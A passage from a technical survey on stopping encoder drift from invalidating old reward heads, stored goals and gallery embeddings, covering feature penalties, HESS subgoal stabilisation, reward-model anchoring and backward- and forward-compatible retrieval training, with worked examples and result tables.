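| Features | Mean of ‖φ′(x) − φ(x)‖² over sampled inputs | Features of inputs unlike the sample |
| Outputs | KL divergence between old and new predictions on sampled inputs | Features, if later layers compensate |

A penalty on changes in the weights (θ) needs no saved inputs, but the distance between weights poorly predicts the distance between features. Reordering a network's hidden units can change its weights a lot without changing its features. Conversely, in a linear encoder, changing one weight by 0.1 changes a feature by 0.1 when the input is 1 and by 10 when the input is 100.

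Language models trained on human feedback usually have an output penalty, the KL term, which keeps their predictions close to those of the starting model. This penalty does not protect a reward head or probe that reads the model's features, because a change in the output weights can exactly cancel a change in the features, as with the swapped axes in the cup example. Every prediction then stays the same, and the KL divergence is zero.

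When the predictions are only nearly equal, the features can differ in ways that no linear map can undo. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that this can happen however small the KL divergence is. A small version of their construction has four labels. One network gives a cup the features (1, 0), a plate (0, 1), a bowl (−1, 0) and a jug (0, −1), and each label's output weights are ρ times the matching vector. A second network swaps the plate and the bowl, in both the features and the output weights. Both networks choose the right label every time and differ only in how they divide the small remaining probability among the wrong ones. As ρ grows, that remainder vanishes:

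| ρ | Probability of the right label | KL divergence | Squared distance between logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.7% | 0.033 | 50 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 0.00045 | 200 |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 0.00000004 | 800 |

A reward head with weights (0, 1) gives the plate a reward of 1 and the bowl a reward of 0 in the first network, and the reverse in the second. No linear head on the second network can restore all four original rewards, even with a bias. The problem also arises in ordinary training. Some of the image classifiers that Nielsen and colleagues trained assigned high probability to the same labels but had dissimilar features.

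The last column of the table compares logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) proved that if two networks' logits are close enough, their features are approximately related by a linear map. A small KL divergence guarantees this only if no label's probability is tiny, and even then the bound is too loose to be useful in practice. If the smallest probability is 0.001, the theorem only limits the squared logit distance to about 190,000 times the KL divergence. In their experiments, a linear probe could still read visual attributes from the features of a student network that matched its teacher's logits, but a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities mostly lost those attributes. If the output weights can also change, matching logits doesn't determine which linear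 map relates the features, so an old reward head may still need refitting.

### Drifting subgoals in HESS

*Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) directly penalises feature movement in HESS, an agent that controls simulated robots, such as a four-legged "ant" that has to cross a maze. The robot receives a reward of 1 for coming within 1.5 units of a distant target and 0 otherwise. Every 50 steps, a high-level policy picks a subgoal g, a point near the robot's current features in a two-dimensional feature space. A low-level policy moves the joints and receives a reward of −‖φ(s) − g‖ at each step, where φ(s) gives the features of the robot's state s.

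The encoder learns at the same time as both policies, by reducing

‖φ(s_t) − φ(s_{t+1})‖ + max(0, δ − ‖φ(s_t) − φ(s_{t+50})‖)

The first term pulls the features of consecutive states together, and the second pushes the features of states separated by 50 steps at least δ apart. The loss depends only on distances, so rotating the whole feature map by 90° leaves it unchanged. But after the rotation, a subgoal that used to send the robot along the corridor might send it into a wall. The high-level policy's past experience also becomes misleading, because it pairs old subgoals with the results they had under an earlier encoder.

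HESS therefore adds the penalty

mean of λ(s) ‖φ(s) − φ_old(s)‖

where φ_old is the encoder just before the current round of training. After ranking the sampled triples of states by their loss, HESS sets λ(s) to 0.1 for the first state in each of the best-fitting 30% and to 0 for all others. States in newly explored parts of the maze tend to fit badly, so their features can still move. With the familiar features held in place, HESS can also train more often on the badly fitting triples, which speeds up learning.

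Li and colleagues plotted the features learned from images for five trips through a U-shaped maze at several points in training. With the penalty, the features near the start hardly changed after 250,000 steps, whereas without it, the features across the whole maze kept changing. Without the penalty, the correct subgoal from the starting position was upwards in feature space at 250,000 steps but to the right at 650,000. A high-level policy that had learned the first direction would have had to unlearn it, although the maze was the same.

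The penalty improved success rates much more with image input than with vector input (the robot's position and joint readings). Li and colleagues explain that image features are harder to learn, while vector features already generalise well. Holding too large a share of the states slowed learning slightly. A continuous λ(s), which falls gradually as the loss rises, did slightly worse than the all-or-nothing rule. Training the encoder every 50 to 150 episodes worked, though results were slightly worse at 50 because the features were less stable. With an interval of 500 episodes, the agent hardly learned the image version of the maze.

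Some drift remained. HESS explores by counting visits to each cell of feature space, but at 200,000 steps these counts did not match the robot's real visits, because the features had changed since step 150,000. Li and colleagues corrected for this with a second measure, which favours subgoals from which the robot can get further, and success fell sharply without it.

### Subgoals without a penalty

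HESS takes its encoder loss from LESSON, an earlier agent trained with no penalty on change (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Subgoal Representations with Slow Dynamics*). LESSON updates its encoder at every step, together with the low-level policy. It still reached 100% success in an ant maze after 1.5 million steps, more than twice as fast as the previous best method of its kind. But the reward in that maze rose steadily as the robot approached the target, so constant feedback could correct the high-level policy. LESSON failed on HESS's tasks, where only arrival earns a reward. That failure is weak evidence for the penalty, because LESSON also lacks HESS's exploration strategy. The ablation that removed only the penalty from HESS is better evidence.

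*HILL*, described in *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Latent Landmark Graphs* (2023), adopted a penalty similar to that of HESS. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement learning*, took a different approach with HLPS, which treats an encoder's output as a noisy measurement of the true features. It smooths the outputs across similar states:

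Z = C(C + σ²I)⁻¹F

F holds the raw features, with one row per state, and Z holds the smoothed features. C holds the similarities between the states, and σ² is the amount of noise. If noise moves one state's features away from those of its neighbours, the smoothing pulls them back.

Wang and colleagues tested HLPS with random starting points and targets and with noise in the robot's position. In a gap-crossing task, the HLPS feature map changed little after 5 million steps, while those of HESS and LESSON kept shifting, and HLPS succeeded more often. HESS was at a disadvantage because its exploration strategy suits a fixed start and target. HLPS also uses a different encoder loss, but a version with a loss like LESSON's did only slightly worse, so the smoothing seems to account for most of the gain.

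However, the formula for Z does not refer to any earlier encoder, so if F rotates by 90°, Z rotates with it. HLPS can therefore suppress erratic changes in how individual states are represented, but it would not protect a stored goal if the whole map rotated.

### Choosing the reference version

HESS measures change from the previous version of the encoder, so its reference moves. Whether the changes add up depends partly on the form of the penalty. Suppose a new task pulls one feature from 0 towards 1, with loss ½a(z − 1)², and the penalty is ½λ(z − z_ref)². The feature settles at

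z = (a + λ z_ref) / (a + λ)

With λ = 9a and the reference fixed at 0, the feature stops at 0.1. If the reference moves to the feature's new position after each round, the feature covers a tenth of the remaining distance to 1 each time and reaches 0.88 after 20 rounds. With a moving reference, the penalty therefore only delays the drift, as a slow copy does.

HESS does not square the distance, so its penalty resists the first small movement as strongly as a large one. In the example, a penalty of λ|z − z_ref| stops the feature at 1 − λ/a (if λ is less than a) and holds it there in later rounds. A stronger pull can still move the feature, and the penalty does not bring it back afterwards. This lack of a return suits HESS because its earliest encoder was barely trained and its policies keep learning. A reward head or goal that must stay valid for years needs the original encoder as its reference.

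Some losses that aim to prevent "encoder drift" do not compare versions at all. Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, added one to TD-MPC2 to help robots cope with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting and colours. During training, VIGOR shifts some images slightly and also overlays others with unrelated pictures. Its encoder-stabilising loss is

‖ z_strong / ‖z_strong‖ − sg(z_weak) / ‖z_weak‖ ‖²

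where z_weak and z_strong are the features of the same frame after the slight and the heavy alteration. The current encoder produces both, so a rotation of all the features leaves the loss unchanged, and an old reward head can fail without any increase in it.

VIGOR helps keep the reward the same when the input changes, such as when the wallpaper is different. Removing the encoder loss lowered its score under unfamiliar visual conditions to 93% of the full system's on one benchmark and 88% on a harder one. Removing a related loss, which makes the predictor give consistent results for altered and unaltered images, lowered the scores to 89% and 46%. If the encoder also changes, the system needs a comparison between the new encoder and the old one.

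### Penalising only changes in the reward

The full squared distance penalises movement in every direction, but a linear reward head responds only to movement along w. Write Δ = φ′(x) − φ(x) for the movement of one input's features, and Δ⊥ for the part of it at right angles to w. Then

‖Δ‖² = (w · Δ)² / ‖w‖² + ‖Δ⊥‖²

Only the first part changes the reward, so a penalty aimed at the objective can leave out the rest:

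mean of (w · (φ′(x) − φ(x)))²

In a reward model with 4,096 features and a linear head, penalising only the feature changes that alter the reward constrains one direction and leaves the other 4,095 free for new learning. It also needs less storage, because it requires only the old reward for each sampled input, whereas penalising all feature changes requires the old feature vector or a copy of the old encoder to recompute it. With several heads, the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each head. For a nonlinear head or a stored goal, the penalty can be the squared difference between the old and new rewards.

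The table shows both penalties, averaged over the upright and spilled cups. It also includes a third penalty, the squared change in the difference between the two cups' rewards.

| Change to the features | Full squared distance | Squared change in reward | Squared change in gap | Upright cup still preferred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° anticlockwise | 0.27 | 0.67 | 1.87 | Yes |
| 30° clockwise | 0.27 | 0.67 | 2.67 | No |
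| Axes swapped | 2 | 1 | 4 | No |
| (1, 1) added to both | 2 | 9 | 0 | Yes |
| Spilled cup moved to (−0.5, 2) | 0.63 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Both cups moved to (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | No |

When the spilled cup moves to (−0.5, 2), the features change a lot but the rewards stay at 2 and 1, which shows the advantage of the narrower penalty. Adding (1, 1) to both cups does not change their ranking, but it incurs the largest reward penalty in the table. Penalising changes in the gap between the rewards avoids this, and is better if the system only compares outcomes and has no threshold. None of the penalties is zero for the anticlockwise turn, although it is harmless, because they all penalise changes in the numbers even when the order stays the same.

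The narrow penalty protects only the heads it includes. When the spilled cup moves to (−0.5, 2), the output of the colour-recognition head with weights (1, −2) changes from −2 to −4.5. The cup's distance from the stored goal (1, 0) grows from 1.41 to 2.5, so a goal-based reward changes too. Anyone who might add another head later, or who uses probes to monitor the same encoder, has a reason to choose the full penalty.

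Both penalties also measure changes only on the sampled inputs. If the sample contains only the two cups, the bare table could move from (0, 0) to (1, 1) without a penalty and earn a reward of 3, more than the upright cup. Both penalties also preserve the old objective's mistakes. If the old encoder did not distinguish a cup of bleach from a cup of water, a new encoder can move the bleach from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.4) without incurring the narrow penalty, but the reward for bleach stays at 2, the same as for water. To correct the reward, somebody has to remove the bleach from the penalised sample, label it and refit the head.

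### Anchoring a reward model

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, used the full squared distance to train reward models for language. A small model learned from human preferences and then labelled new pairs of responses, and a model several times larger learned from those labels. Le and colleagues suspected that fitting one dataset's imperfect labels made the larger model lose general features it would need on other datasets. Their method, Representation Anchoring, runs a frozen copy of the larger model, taken before this training, on the same text. It penalises the squared distance between the two models' last-layer features, averaged over the tokens of each response.

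They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer3, a collection of preferences, and tested them on it and two other collections. The table gives the gain in accuracy over the small model, in percentage points.

| Restriction on training | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Scaling the finished weight change to 75% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Stopping early | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
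| Training fewer weights | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Penalty on weights | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Penalty on features | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

Every restriction helped on the unfamiliar datasets. The feature penalty did best on two of the three, and the weight penalty did best on UltraFeedback. Newly trained linear probes also predicted preferences more accurately from the anchored model's features, reaching 75.2% on HelpSteer3 compared with 71.1% without the penalty. Running the frozen copy added about 14% to the training time.

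These experiments show that a model can still learn its new task when changes to its features are limited, and that the limit can help when the new labels are unreliable or narrow. But each model trained a new head along with its features, so the results don't show whether an old reward head would still work.

### The price of a strong penalty

Le and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The weakest gave the best accuracy, or tied for it, in all nine comparisons. They did not report results for weaker penalties, so the best weight may be lower still. The models with the strongest penalty stayed closest to the original features. The most accurate model moved further from them, but not as far as the unpenalised models.

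A strong penalty could be worse than none. When Qwen3-8B was trained on UltraFeedback, its accuracy on Anthropic Helpful was 63.5% without the penalty, 65.2% with the weakest penalty and 60.6% with the strongest. When it was trained on HelpSteer3, even the weakest penalty lowered its accuracy on Anthropic Helpful, from 59.4% to 56.8%. In retrieval, plain squared-distance matching has also failed to make new embeddings work with old ones.

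The one-feature example shows why the price rises so quickly. With the reference fixed at 0, three settings give:

| Penalty weight | Share of the desired movement allowed | Share of the new task's loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| a/9 | 90% | 1% |
| a | 50% | 25% |
| 9a | 10% | 81% |

If the new task needs the features to move in the penalised direction, a penalty that nearly stops the drift also nearly stops the learning. The narrow penalty has the same trade-off along w but doesn't restrict movement at right angles to it, so it is most useful when the new task has little to do with the reward.

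### Setting the weight

The full penalty depends on the scale of the features, so a weight that works for one model may not suit another. Doubling every feature, for example, quadruples the penalty. The reward penalty is easier to interpret, because an engineer can start from the largest acceptable change in reward. If the two closest outcomes that matter differ in reward by one point, their order cannot change as long as each reward moves by less than half a point.

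The engineer can then train with several weights, each ten times the last, and keep the smallest that meets this limit on held-out inputs. A cheaper alternative adjusts the weight during a single run:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(D − ε))

D is the current penalty, ε is its target and η is a step size. The weight rises when the drift is above the target and falls when it is below, so the penalty restricts the encoder's learning only as much as the target requires.

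D is an average, so it can meet the target even when one reward has changed a lot. Over 1,000 inputs, an average squared change of 0.001 could mean that every reward changed by about 0.03, or that one reward changed by 1 and the rest stayed the same. Checking the largest change as well as the average catches the second case. If the reward for an important input keeps changing too much, giving that input more weight in the penalty restricts the encoder less than raising λ for every input.

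## Training a new encoder to work with old embeddings

A penalty on feature changes usually applies to an encoder that continues training from its earlier weights. The problem is harder in retrieval systems, where a new encoder may have a different architecture and start from random weights but must still work with vectors that the old encoder produced.

An image search service stores a vector for every picture it can return, and these vectors form its gallery. It encodes each incoming picture, the query, and returns the pictures whose vectors are closest. Without training for compatibility, a new encoder's queries are useless against the old gallery, so the operator usually has to encode every stored picture again, which is called backfilling. At the earlier example's rate of 550 items a second, backfilling a billion items would take 21 days. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Boundary-aware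 Backward-Compatible Representation via Adversarial Learning in Image Retrieval* that the old model and database must also keep running in the meantime. Backfilling is impossible if the operator has deleted the original pictures, for example to protect privacy.

A backward-compatible encoder avoids this, because the service can compare its vectors directly with the old ones.

### Two definitions of compatibility

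Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, gave a strict definition and a practical one. Let φ be the old encoder, φ′ the new one and d a distance. The strict definition covers every pair of pictures x and z:

d(φ′(x), φ(z)) ≤ d(φ(x), φ(z)) if they show the same person

d(φ′(x), φ(z)) ≥ d(φ(x), φ(z)) if they show different people

A new vector must be at least as close to the same person's old vectors as the vector it replaces was, and at least as far from other people's old vectors.

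Taken literally, these conditions leave almost no room for improvement. If a picture counts as a pair with itself, the first condition requires a distance of zero, so φ′(x) must equal φ(x). Even without such pairs, if a picture's old vector lies exactly halfway between those of two other pictures of the same person, its new vector must be the same, because any change would move it further from one of them. Checking every pair is also impractical for a large gallery.

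The practical definition uses a measure of search accuracy, M, whose first argument encodes the queries and whose second encodes the gallery:

M(φ′, φ) > M(φ, φ)

New queries against the old gallery must beat old queries against the same gallery. Keeping the old encoder satisfies the strict definition but fails this one, because the inequality requires an improvement. Shen and colleagues also measure the size of the improvement as a share of what full backfilling would bring:

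(M(φ′, φ) − M(φ, φ)) / (M(φ\*, φ\*) − M(φ, φ))

Here φ\* is the best new encoder available without any concern for compatibility.

### The old classifier as a fixed judge

Face-recognition encoders are commonly trained with a classifier that holds one weight vector per person and scores each picture's features against all of them. After training, the service discards the classifier and uses only the features, so it can also recognise people who were not in the training data.

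Backward-compatible training, or BCT, brings the old classifier back. With h for the old classifier and h′ for the new one, the loss is

L(h′, φ′) + λ · L(h, φ′)

where L is the classification loss. One training step works like this:

1. The new encoder turns a batch of labelled pictures into features.
2. The new classifier scores the features, and the first term compares its answers with the labels.
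3. The old classifier scores the same features, and the second term compares its answers with the labels.
4. The gradient updates the new encoder and the new classifier. The old classifier stays fixed.

The old encoder placed each person's pictures near that person's weight vector in h. If the new features also score well under h, they lie in the same region, near the old gallery vectors. Rotating the whole feature space would match most people's features to the wrong weight vectors, so the second term penalises it heavily.

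The new encoder may have a different architecture, but its features must match the old classifier's input size. When Shen and colleagues doubled the number of features from 128 to 256, they passed only the first 128 to the old classifier. Learning a linear map between the two sizes did not work.

New training data often include people for whom h has no weight vector. Shen and colleagues tried three solutions. The simplest applies the second term only to the old training pictures. Another creates a weight vector for each new person by averaging the old encoder's features over that person's pictures. The third, a form of distillation, passes a new person's picture through both encoders and applies h to each output. It then trains the new encoder so that its probabilities match those from the old encoder.

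### Results on faces

Shen and colleagues trained the old encoder on half of the 59,000 people in a celebrity photo collection and the new encoder on all of them. They tested both on IJB-C, a benchmark with 3,531 people. In verification, the system decides whether two sets of pictures show the same person, and the score is the share of same-person pairs it accepts when it wrongly accepts one in 10,000 pairs of different people. In search, the score is the share of queries that find the right person when 1% of queries for people outside the gallery being searched produce a match.

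| Extra loss during training | Verification, new against old | Search, new against old | Verification, all new | Search, all new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 87.0% | 76.9% |
| Squared distance to old features | 3.1% | 0.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| BCT on old training pictures | 80.3% | 67.2% | 85.4% | 73.9% |
| BCT on all pictures, distillation | 80.3% | 69.0% | 85.0% | 73.6% |
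| BCT on all pictures, averaged weights | 80.6% | 70.7% | 85.6% | 74.4% |

The old encoder on both sides scored 77.9% in verification and 59.3% in search, so all three forms of BCT pass the practical test. The best form gained 11.4 points in search without re-embedding the gallery, which is 65% of the gain from backfilling with an unconstrained encoder.

Whether an encoder passes can depend on the error rate used in the test. When verification allowed one false match in 100, the version with averaged weights scored 95.2%, slightly below the old encoder's 95.4%. BCT helps little when the old encoder is already good. With an old encoder trained on 90% of the people, the verification score fell from 86.6% to 86.3% and the search score stayed at about 74.5%. These scores rely on a new threshold chosen for each pair of encoders, so they do not show that an old threshold still works.

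Deeper networks and wider features didn't break compatibility, but two other changes did. Adding a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to the new encoder's output cut search accuracy to 17.7%. Shen and colleagues suggest that features without negative entries are hard to match with old ones that have them. Compatibility also failed when the old encoder was trained with an ordinary softmax loss and the new one with a loss based on angles. Search accuracy was then 45.5%, compared with 54.2% for the old encoder.

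### Why matching the old vectors failed

The result in the squared-distance row is surprising, because penalizing the distance between each new vector and its old counterpart seems like the most direct way to make the two encoders compatible. Shen and colleagues think this constraint may be too local and too restrictive.

Unlike BCT, the distance penalty can preserve the old encoder's mistakes. Suppose the old classifier's weight vectors are (1, 0) for Ann and (0, 1) for Bob, and the old encoder mapped a blurry picture of Ann to (0.4, 0.6), which scores higher for Bob. The distance penalty pulls the new features towards that same point. BCT uses the label "Ann", so it pulls them towards the region where Ann scores higher. It also doesn't require a specific point in that region, which leaves the new encoder more freedom.

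This explains why distance matching might do worse than BCT, but not why it scored almost zero. Perfect matching would have reproduced the old encoder's 59.3%. The penalty must have left the features far from their targets. Later experiments with other settings had much better results.

### Chains of several versions

A service that upgrades its encoder regularly may end up with queries embedded by its third encoder and a gallery embedded by its first. Shen and colleagues trained three versions of an encoder on 25%, 50% and 100% of the people in the training data, and trained each new version to be compatible only with the one just before it.

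| Query encoder | Search in the first version's gallery | Search in the second version's gallery |
|---|---|---|
| First | 22.6% | – |
| Second | 39.0% | 56.1% |
| Third | 36.1% | 66.1% |

The third version passes the compatibility test against the first gallery, even though it was trained without the first classifier. But it does worse on that gallery than the second version, despite being trained on twice as many people. Some compatibility is therefore lost with each upgrade, and two upgrades are too few to show how the loss grows.

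In *A Stationary (and Therefore Compatible) Representation is All You Need*, Biondi, Pernici and colleagues (2026) tested chains of up to 31 versions. Each version continues from the last and trains on a few new classes plus 20 saved images of each old class. They counted a pair of versions as compatible if the later version's queries searched the earlier version's gallery better than the earlier version's own queries did. On small images of everyday objects, BCT made the only pair compatible in a chain of two, but only 10% of pairs in a chain of seven and 1% in a chain of 31. This drop comes partly from forgetting, which Shen and colleagues avoided by training every version on all the data, but which a continually trained agent would face.

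### The price, and storing information for the future

Training a new encoder to be compatible with old embeddings lowers its own accuracy. In face search, with the whole gallery re-encoded, the BCT encoders scored 2.5 to 3.3 points below the unconstrained one. *Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems* (Ramanujan, Vasu and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger drop on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The old encoder had trained on 500 of its 1,000 classes and the new one on all of them. BCT lowered the new encoder's accuracy from 68.1% to 62.4%. Against the old gallery, the BCT encoder scored 46.9%, compared with 46.5% for the old encoder. A service using BCT would therefore have gained 0.4 points before re-encoding its gallery, but its accuracy afterwards would have been 5.7 points lower than without BCT.

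Their alternative, forward-compatible training (FCT), leaves the new encoder unconstrained and converts the gallery instead. However, the old encoder may have discarded information that the new one needs. In their example, an old encoder learns to separate red objects from blue ones, and a later task also requires telling circles from squares. If the old vectors record only colour, no conversion can recover shape from them.

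FCT therefore prepares for an upgrade before anyone knows what it will be. When a picture enters the gallery, a second network ψ computes extra features, called side information, and the service stores them next to the ordinary vector. Ramanujan and colleagues trained ψ without labels, by teaching it to recognise altered copies of the same picture, so that its features would not be specific to the old task. Once the new encoder exists, they train a small network T to minimise

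‖T(φ(x), ψ(x)) − φ′(x)‖²

and apply T to every stored pair of vectors. The original pictures are no longer necessary.

The table gives the share of queries whose closest gallery picture was correct.

| Data | Old encoder only | BCT, old gallery | FCT, converted gallery | BCT, backfilled | Unconstrained, backfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 46.5% | 46.9% | 65.0% | 62.4% | 68.1% |
| Places (scenes) | 29.6% | 30.4% | 35.8% | 34.9% | 37.0% |
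| VGGFace2 (faces) | 84.0% | 84.2% | 92.5% | 95.1% | 96.6% |

Forward-compatible training (FCT) beats backward-compatible training (BCT) by 18.1 points on ImageNet, but side information accounts for only 3.2 of them. A conversion network given only the old vectors reached 61.8%. So the old vectors already held a lot of information about the 500 classes missing from the old training data, but the distances between them, which BCT has to use as they are, did not reflect it.

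Side information mattered more when Ramanujan and colleagues converted a gallery through two upgrades. Accuracy was 57.4% with it and 44.9% without it. The choice of ψ also mattered. A network trained to reconstruct the picture added almost nothing (62.0%), while a second copy of the old encoder, trained from a different random start, reached 63.5%.

The comparison with BCT is not entirely fair, since FCT has to process every vector in the gallery and BCT leaves the gallery unchanged. In the ImageNet experiment, side information also doubled the number of features stored for each picture. Byun (2026), in *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility*, objects that such extra features are often unavailable and that converting a very large database takes substantial resources. Byun also criticises BCT because it requires retraining and access to the model's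 weights, and can damage what a pretrained model already does well.

A more basic limit of FCT is that an agent with a learned reward would still need to refit its old reward head. Ramanujan and colleagues note that nearest-neighbour search works on the converted vectors immediately, but a trained model that takes them as input needs an update. FCT could convert a stored goal to the new space, but an agent that has kept its goal pictures can encode them again instead.

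### Looser and tighter constraints on old classes

Most later work kept the old gallery untouched and tried to reduce the cost of BCT. Pan and colleagues' method, AdvBCT, does not use the old classifier's weights. It computes the centre of each class's old features and draws a boundary around it. New features pay a penalty only when they fall outside:

max(0, distance to the old centre − r)

Training sets the radius r for each class, within limits. AdvBCT also trains a discriminator, a network that predicts which encoder produced a vector, and trains the new encoder to make those predictions wrong.

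The discriminator alone does not make the new encoder compatible with the old one. On pictures of Paris landmarks, the old encoder scored 75.5 on mean average precision, a measure of ranking quality. New queries against the old gallery scored 4.4 with only the discriminator and an ordinary classification loss, 77.2 when the boundary replaced the discriminator, and 78.6 with both. The discriminator can fail alone because two encoders can produce the same overall cloud of vectors while assigning them to different pictures, as in the example of the two cups with swapped axes.

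Pan and colleagues also ran five methods under the same conditions. When the new data added classes, AdvBCT scored 54.8 on Oxford landmarks against the old gallery, just above the old encoder's 54.3, while BCT failed to match the old encoder, scoring 53.4. UniBCT did better, at 57.8, but on a backfilled gallery it scored 59.1 and AdvBCT scored 64.5. AdvBCT also slightly beat the unconstrained encoder's 63.9 on the backfilled gallery, so compatibility does not always reduce accuracy.

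*MixBCT* (2023) argues that class centres are a poor guide when the old encoder was bad, because each class's old features are then widely scattered. Instead of adding a separate compatibility loss, it replaces 30% of the new features in each training batch with old features of the same images, and trains a single new classifier on the mixture. The classifier has to accommodate the spread of each class's old features, and the new features have to be compatible with that spread. The method also discards the 10% of old features furthest from their class centres.

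The results below are for face search with a weak old encoder, and the old and new training data had no people in common.

| Method | New queries, old gallery | New queries, new gallery |
|---|---|---|
| Old encoder throughout | 42.8% | – |
| No constraint | 0% | 92.7% |
| BCT | 42.5% | 92.9% |
| AdvBCT | 59.3% | 91.5% |
| Distance to old features, weight 10 | 67.5% | 89.6% |
| MixBCT | 69.7% | 92.2% |

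BCT narrowly failed, while matching the old vectors, the method that had scored 0.5% in 2020, came second. The weight of the penalty seems to explain much of the difference from 2020. In a further sweep, which also left out the outlying old features, a weight of 1 gave 40.5% against the old gallery and failed the test, while a weight of 5 gave 61.6% and passed. A weight of 20 gave 67.1%, but accuracy with a new gallery dropped to 86.2%. The experiments differ in other ways too. Shen and colleagues applied the penalty only to the old training pictures, whereas *MixBCT* applied it to all the pictures that trained the new encoder. Matching the old vectors can fail badly, as it did in 2020, but the later results show that it works with a suitable weight, though the new encoder loses some accuracy.

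When the old encoder was already good, the choice of method hardly mattered. The six methods that *MixBCT* compared scored between 89.4% and 90.7%, all above the old encoder's 87.8%.

### Fixing the class directions in advance

BCT trains each encoder to work with its predecessor's classifier. Biondi and colleagues instead give every version the same classifier, fixed before any training. Its weight vectors point to the corners of a regular simplex, the shape that generalises the triangle and the tetrahedron, so all classes are equally far apart. Two features allow three classes, 120° apart, and d features allow d + 1. Unused corners are reserved for future classes.

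In *Stationary Representations*, Biondi, Pernici and colleagues (2024) proved that this arrangement comes as close as possible to the strict definition of compatibility but does not fully satisfy it. In 2026 they proved that, when distance is measured by angle, both inequalities hold on average, though individual pairs can still violate them. The proof assumes that each class's features cluster more tightly after every update and that the network is flexible enough to place each input's features independently.

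A class's features can keep the same average direction while their finer structure changes, so the 2026 method adds a loss that ties each picture's new features to its features in the previous version. In the chains described earlier, the method passed for 86% of pairs when the chain had seven versions and 49% when it had 31. On a second dataset with 31 versions, it passed for 77% of pairs, while BCT passed for under 1%.

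Fixed directions require more features as the number of classes grows. An experiment with room for 22,000 classes used 21,999 features, compared with 768 for the other methods. Search accuracy can also be lower. With seven versions on pictures of birds, it averaged 41.5% for the fixed simplex and 45.2% for BCT.

A reward head could use the same idea. Suppose every version of the encoder maps upright cups, spilled cups and bare tables to the three corners (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A head with weights (1, 0.58) and a bias of 1 then gives rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and it stays valid as long as later versions keep those corners. However, this preserves only the distinctions between the named classes. An upright cup of water and an upright cup of bleach would share a corner, and later versions could change how their embeddings differ within it.

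### Which methods researchers still compare against

In 2026, BCT and AdvBCT remain baselines in work with labelled classes. Biondi and colleagues tested both, along with LCE, a 2021 method that aligns class centres. Work on image–text search has largely stopped using them as baselines, because its training data pair pictures with captions and have no class labels. In *RELAY*, Wang, Qin and Zhang (2026) mention BCT, AdvBCT and FCT only as earlier work and compare against newer methods such as BT², XBT and FastFill. FastFill continues FCT's approach of converting the old gallery. New variants of backward-compatible training also keep appearing. *Learning Along the Arrow of Time* (2025), for example, places the embeddings in a curved, hyperbolic space.

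### The old classifier as an old reward head

The parallel with rewards is exact in the loss. Replace the old classifier with an old reward head w, and the class labels with reward labels y:

new-task loss + λ · mean of (w · φ′(x) − y)²

The head stays fixed while the encoder is trained to produce features that the old head scores correctly. Refitting does the reverse, fixing the encoder and training the head. Keeping the head fixed is useful when nobody can change it, for example because an auditor has approved it or several systems share it.

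*A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes a job-matching service in which many models used the same embeddings, and retraining them all after an upgrade took months or quarters. The service's engineers learned a linear map from each new version's embeddings to those of the previous version, so the other models did not always need retraining, and they saw no loss in live tests. This map is an adapter rather than backward-compatible training (BCT), but the models that use it are like an old reward head in that they were trained on earlier embeddings.

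The parallel is weaker here because an old reward head constrains the new features less than an old classifier does. A classifier for half of 59,000 people has about 29,500 weight vectors in a space of 128 features, so it constrains the features in every direction. A reward head has one weight vector and constrains them only along that direction. Suppose a new encoder starts with the cups' axes swapped, with the upright cup at (0, 1) and the spilled cup at (1, 0). If training uses only the second term of the loss and the features can move freely, they shift along w = (2, 1) until the upright cup is at (0.4, 1.2) and the spilled cup is at (0.6, −0.2). The old head's rewards are then 2 and 1 again. But the stored goal (1, 0) is 1.34 away from the upright cup and only 0.45 from the spilled one, so a goal-based reward is still higher for the spilled cup. The loss therefore needs a separate term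 for each head and each stored goal.

Labels make a larger difference. In retrieval, the label "Ann" corrects the old encoder's mistake about the blurry picture, and the final test uses labels to check whether a search found the right person. Many reward heads, by contrast, have few labels beyond those used to train them. Replacing the label y with the old reward, w · φ(x), turns the second term into the previous section's penalty on reward changes, which preserves the old head's mistakes.

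The practical test fails in the same way. If M measures agreement with the old rewards, the old encoder scores 100% and no new encoder can do better. The test could only confirm that the new encoder reproduces the old rewards, including the wrong ones.

Yang, Liu and Zhao (2026) argue in *VIBRA* that an encoder trained to imitate the old query vectors can at best reproduce the old ranking, including its confident errors. They instead train the encoder towards the items that a query should retrieve, using captions as labels together with the new model's own ranking. On unchanged galleries, this raised the share of queries with a correct first result by an average of 6.5 percentage points over the old model, and by up to 18.

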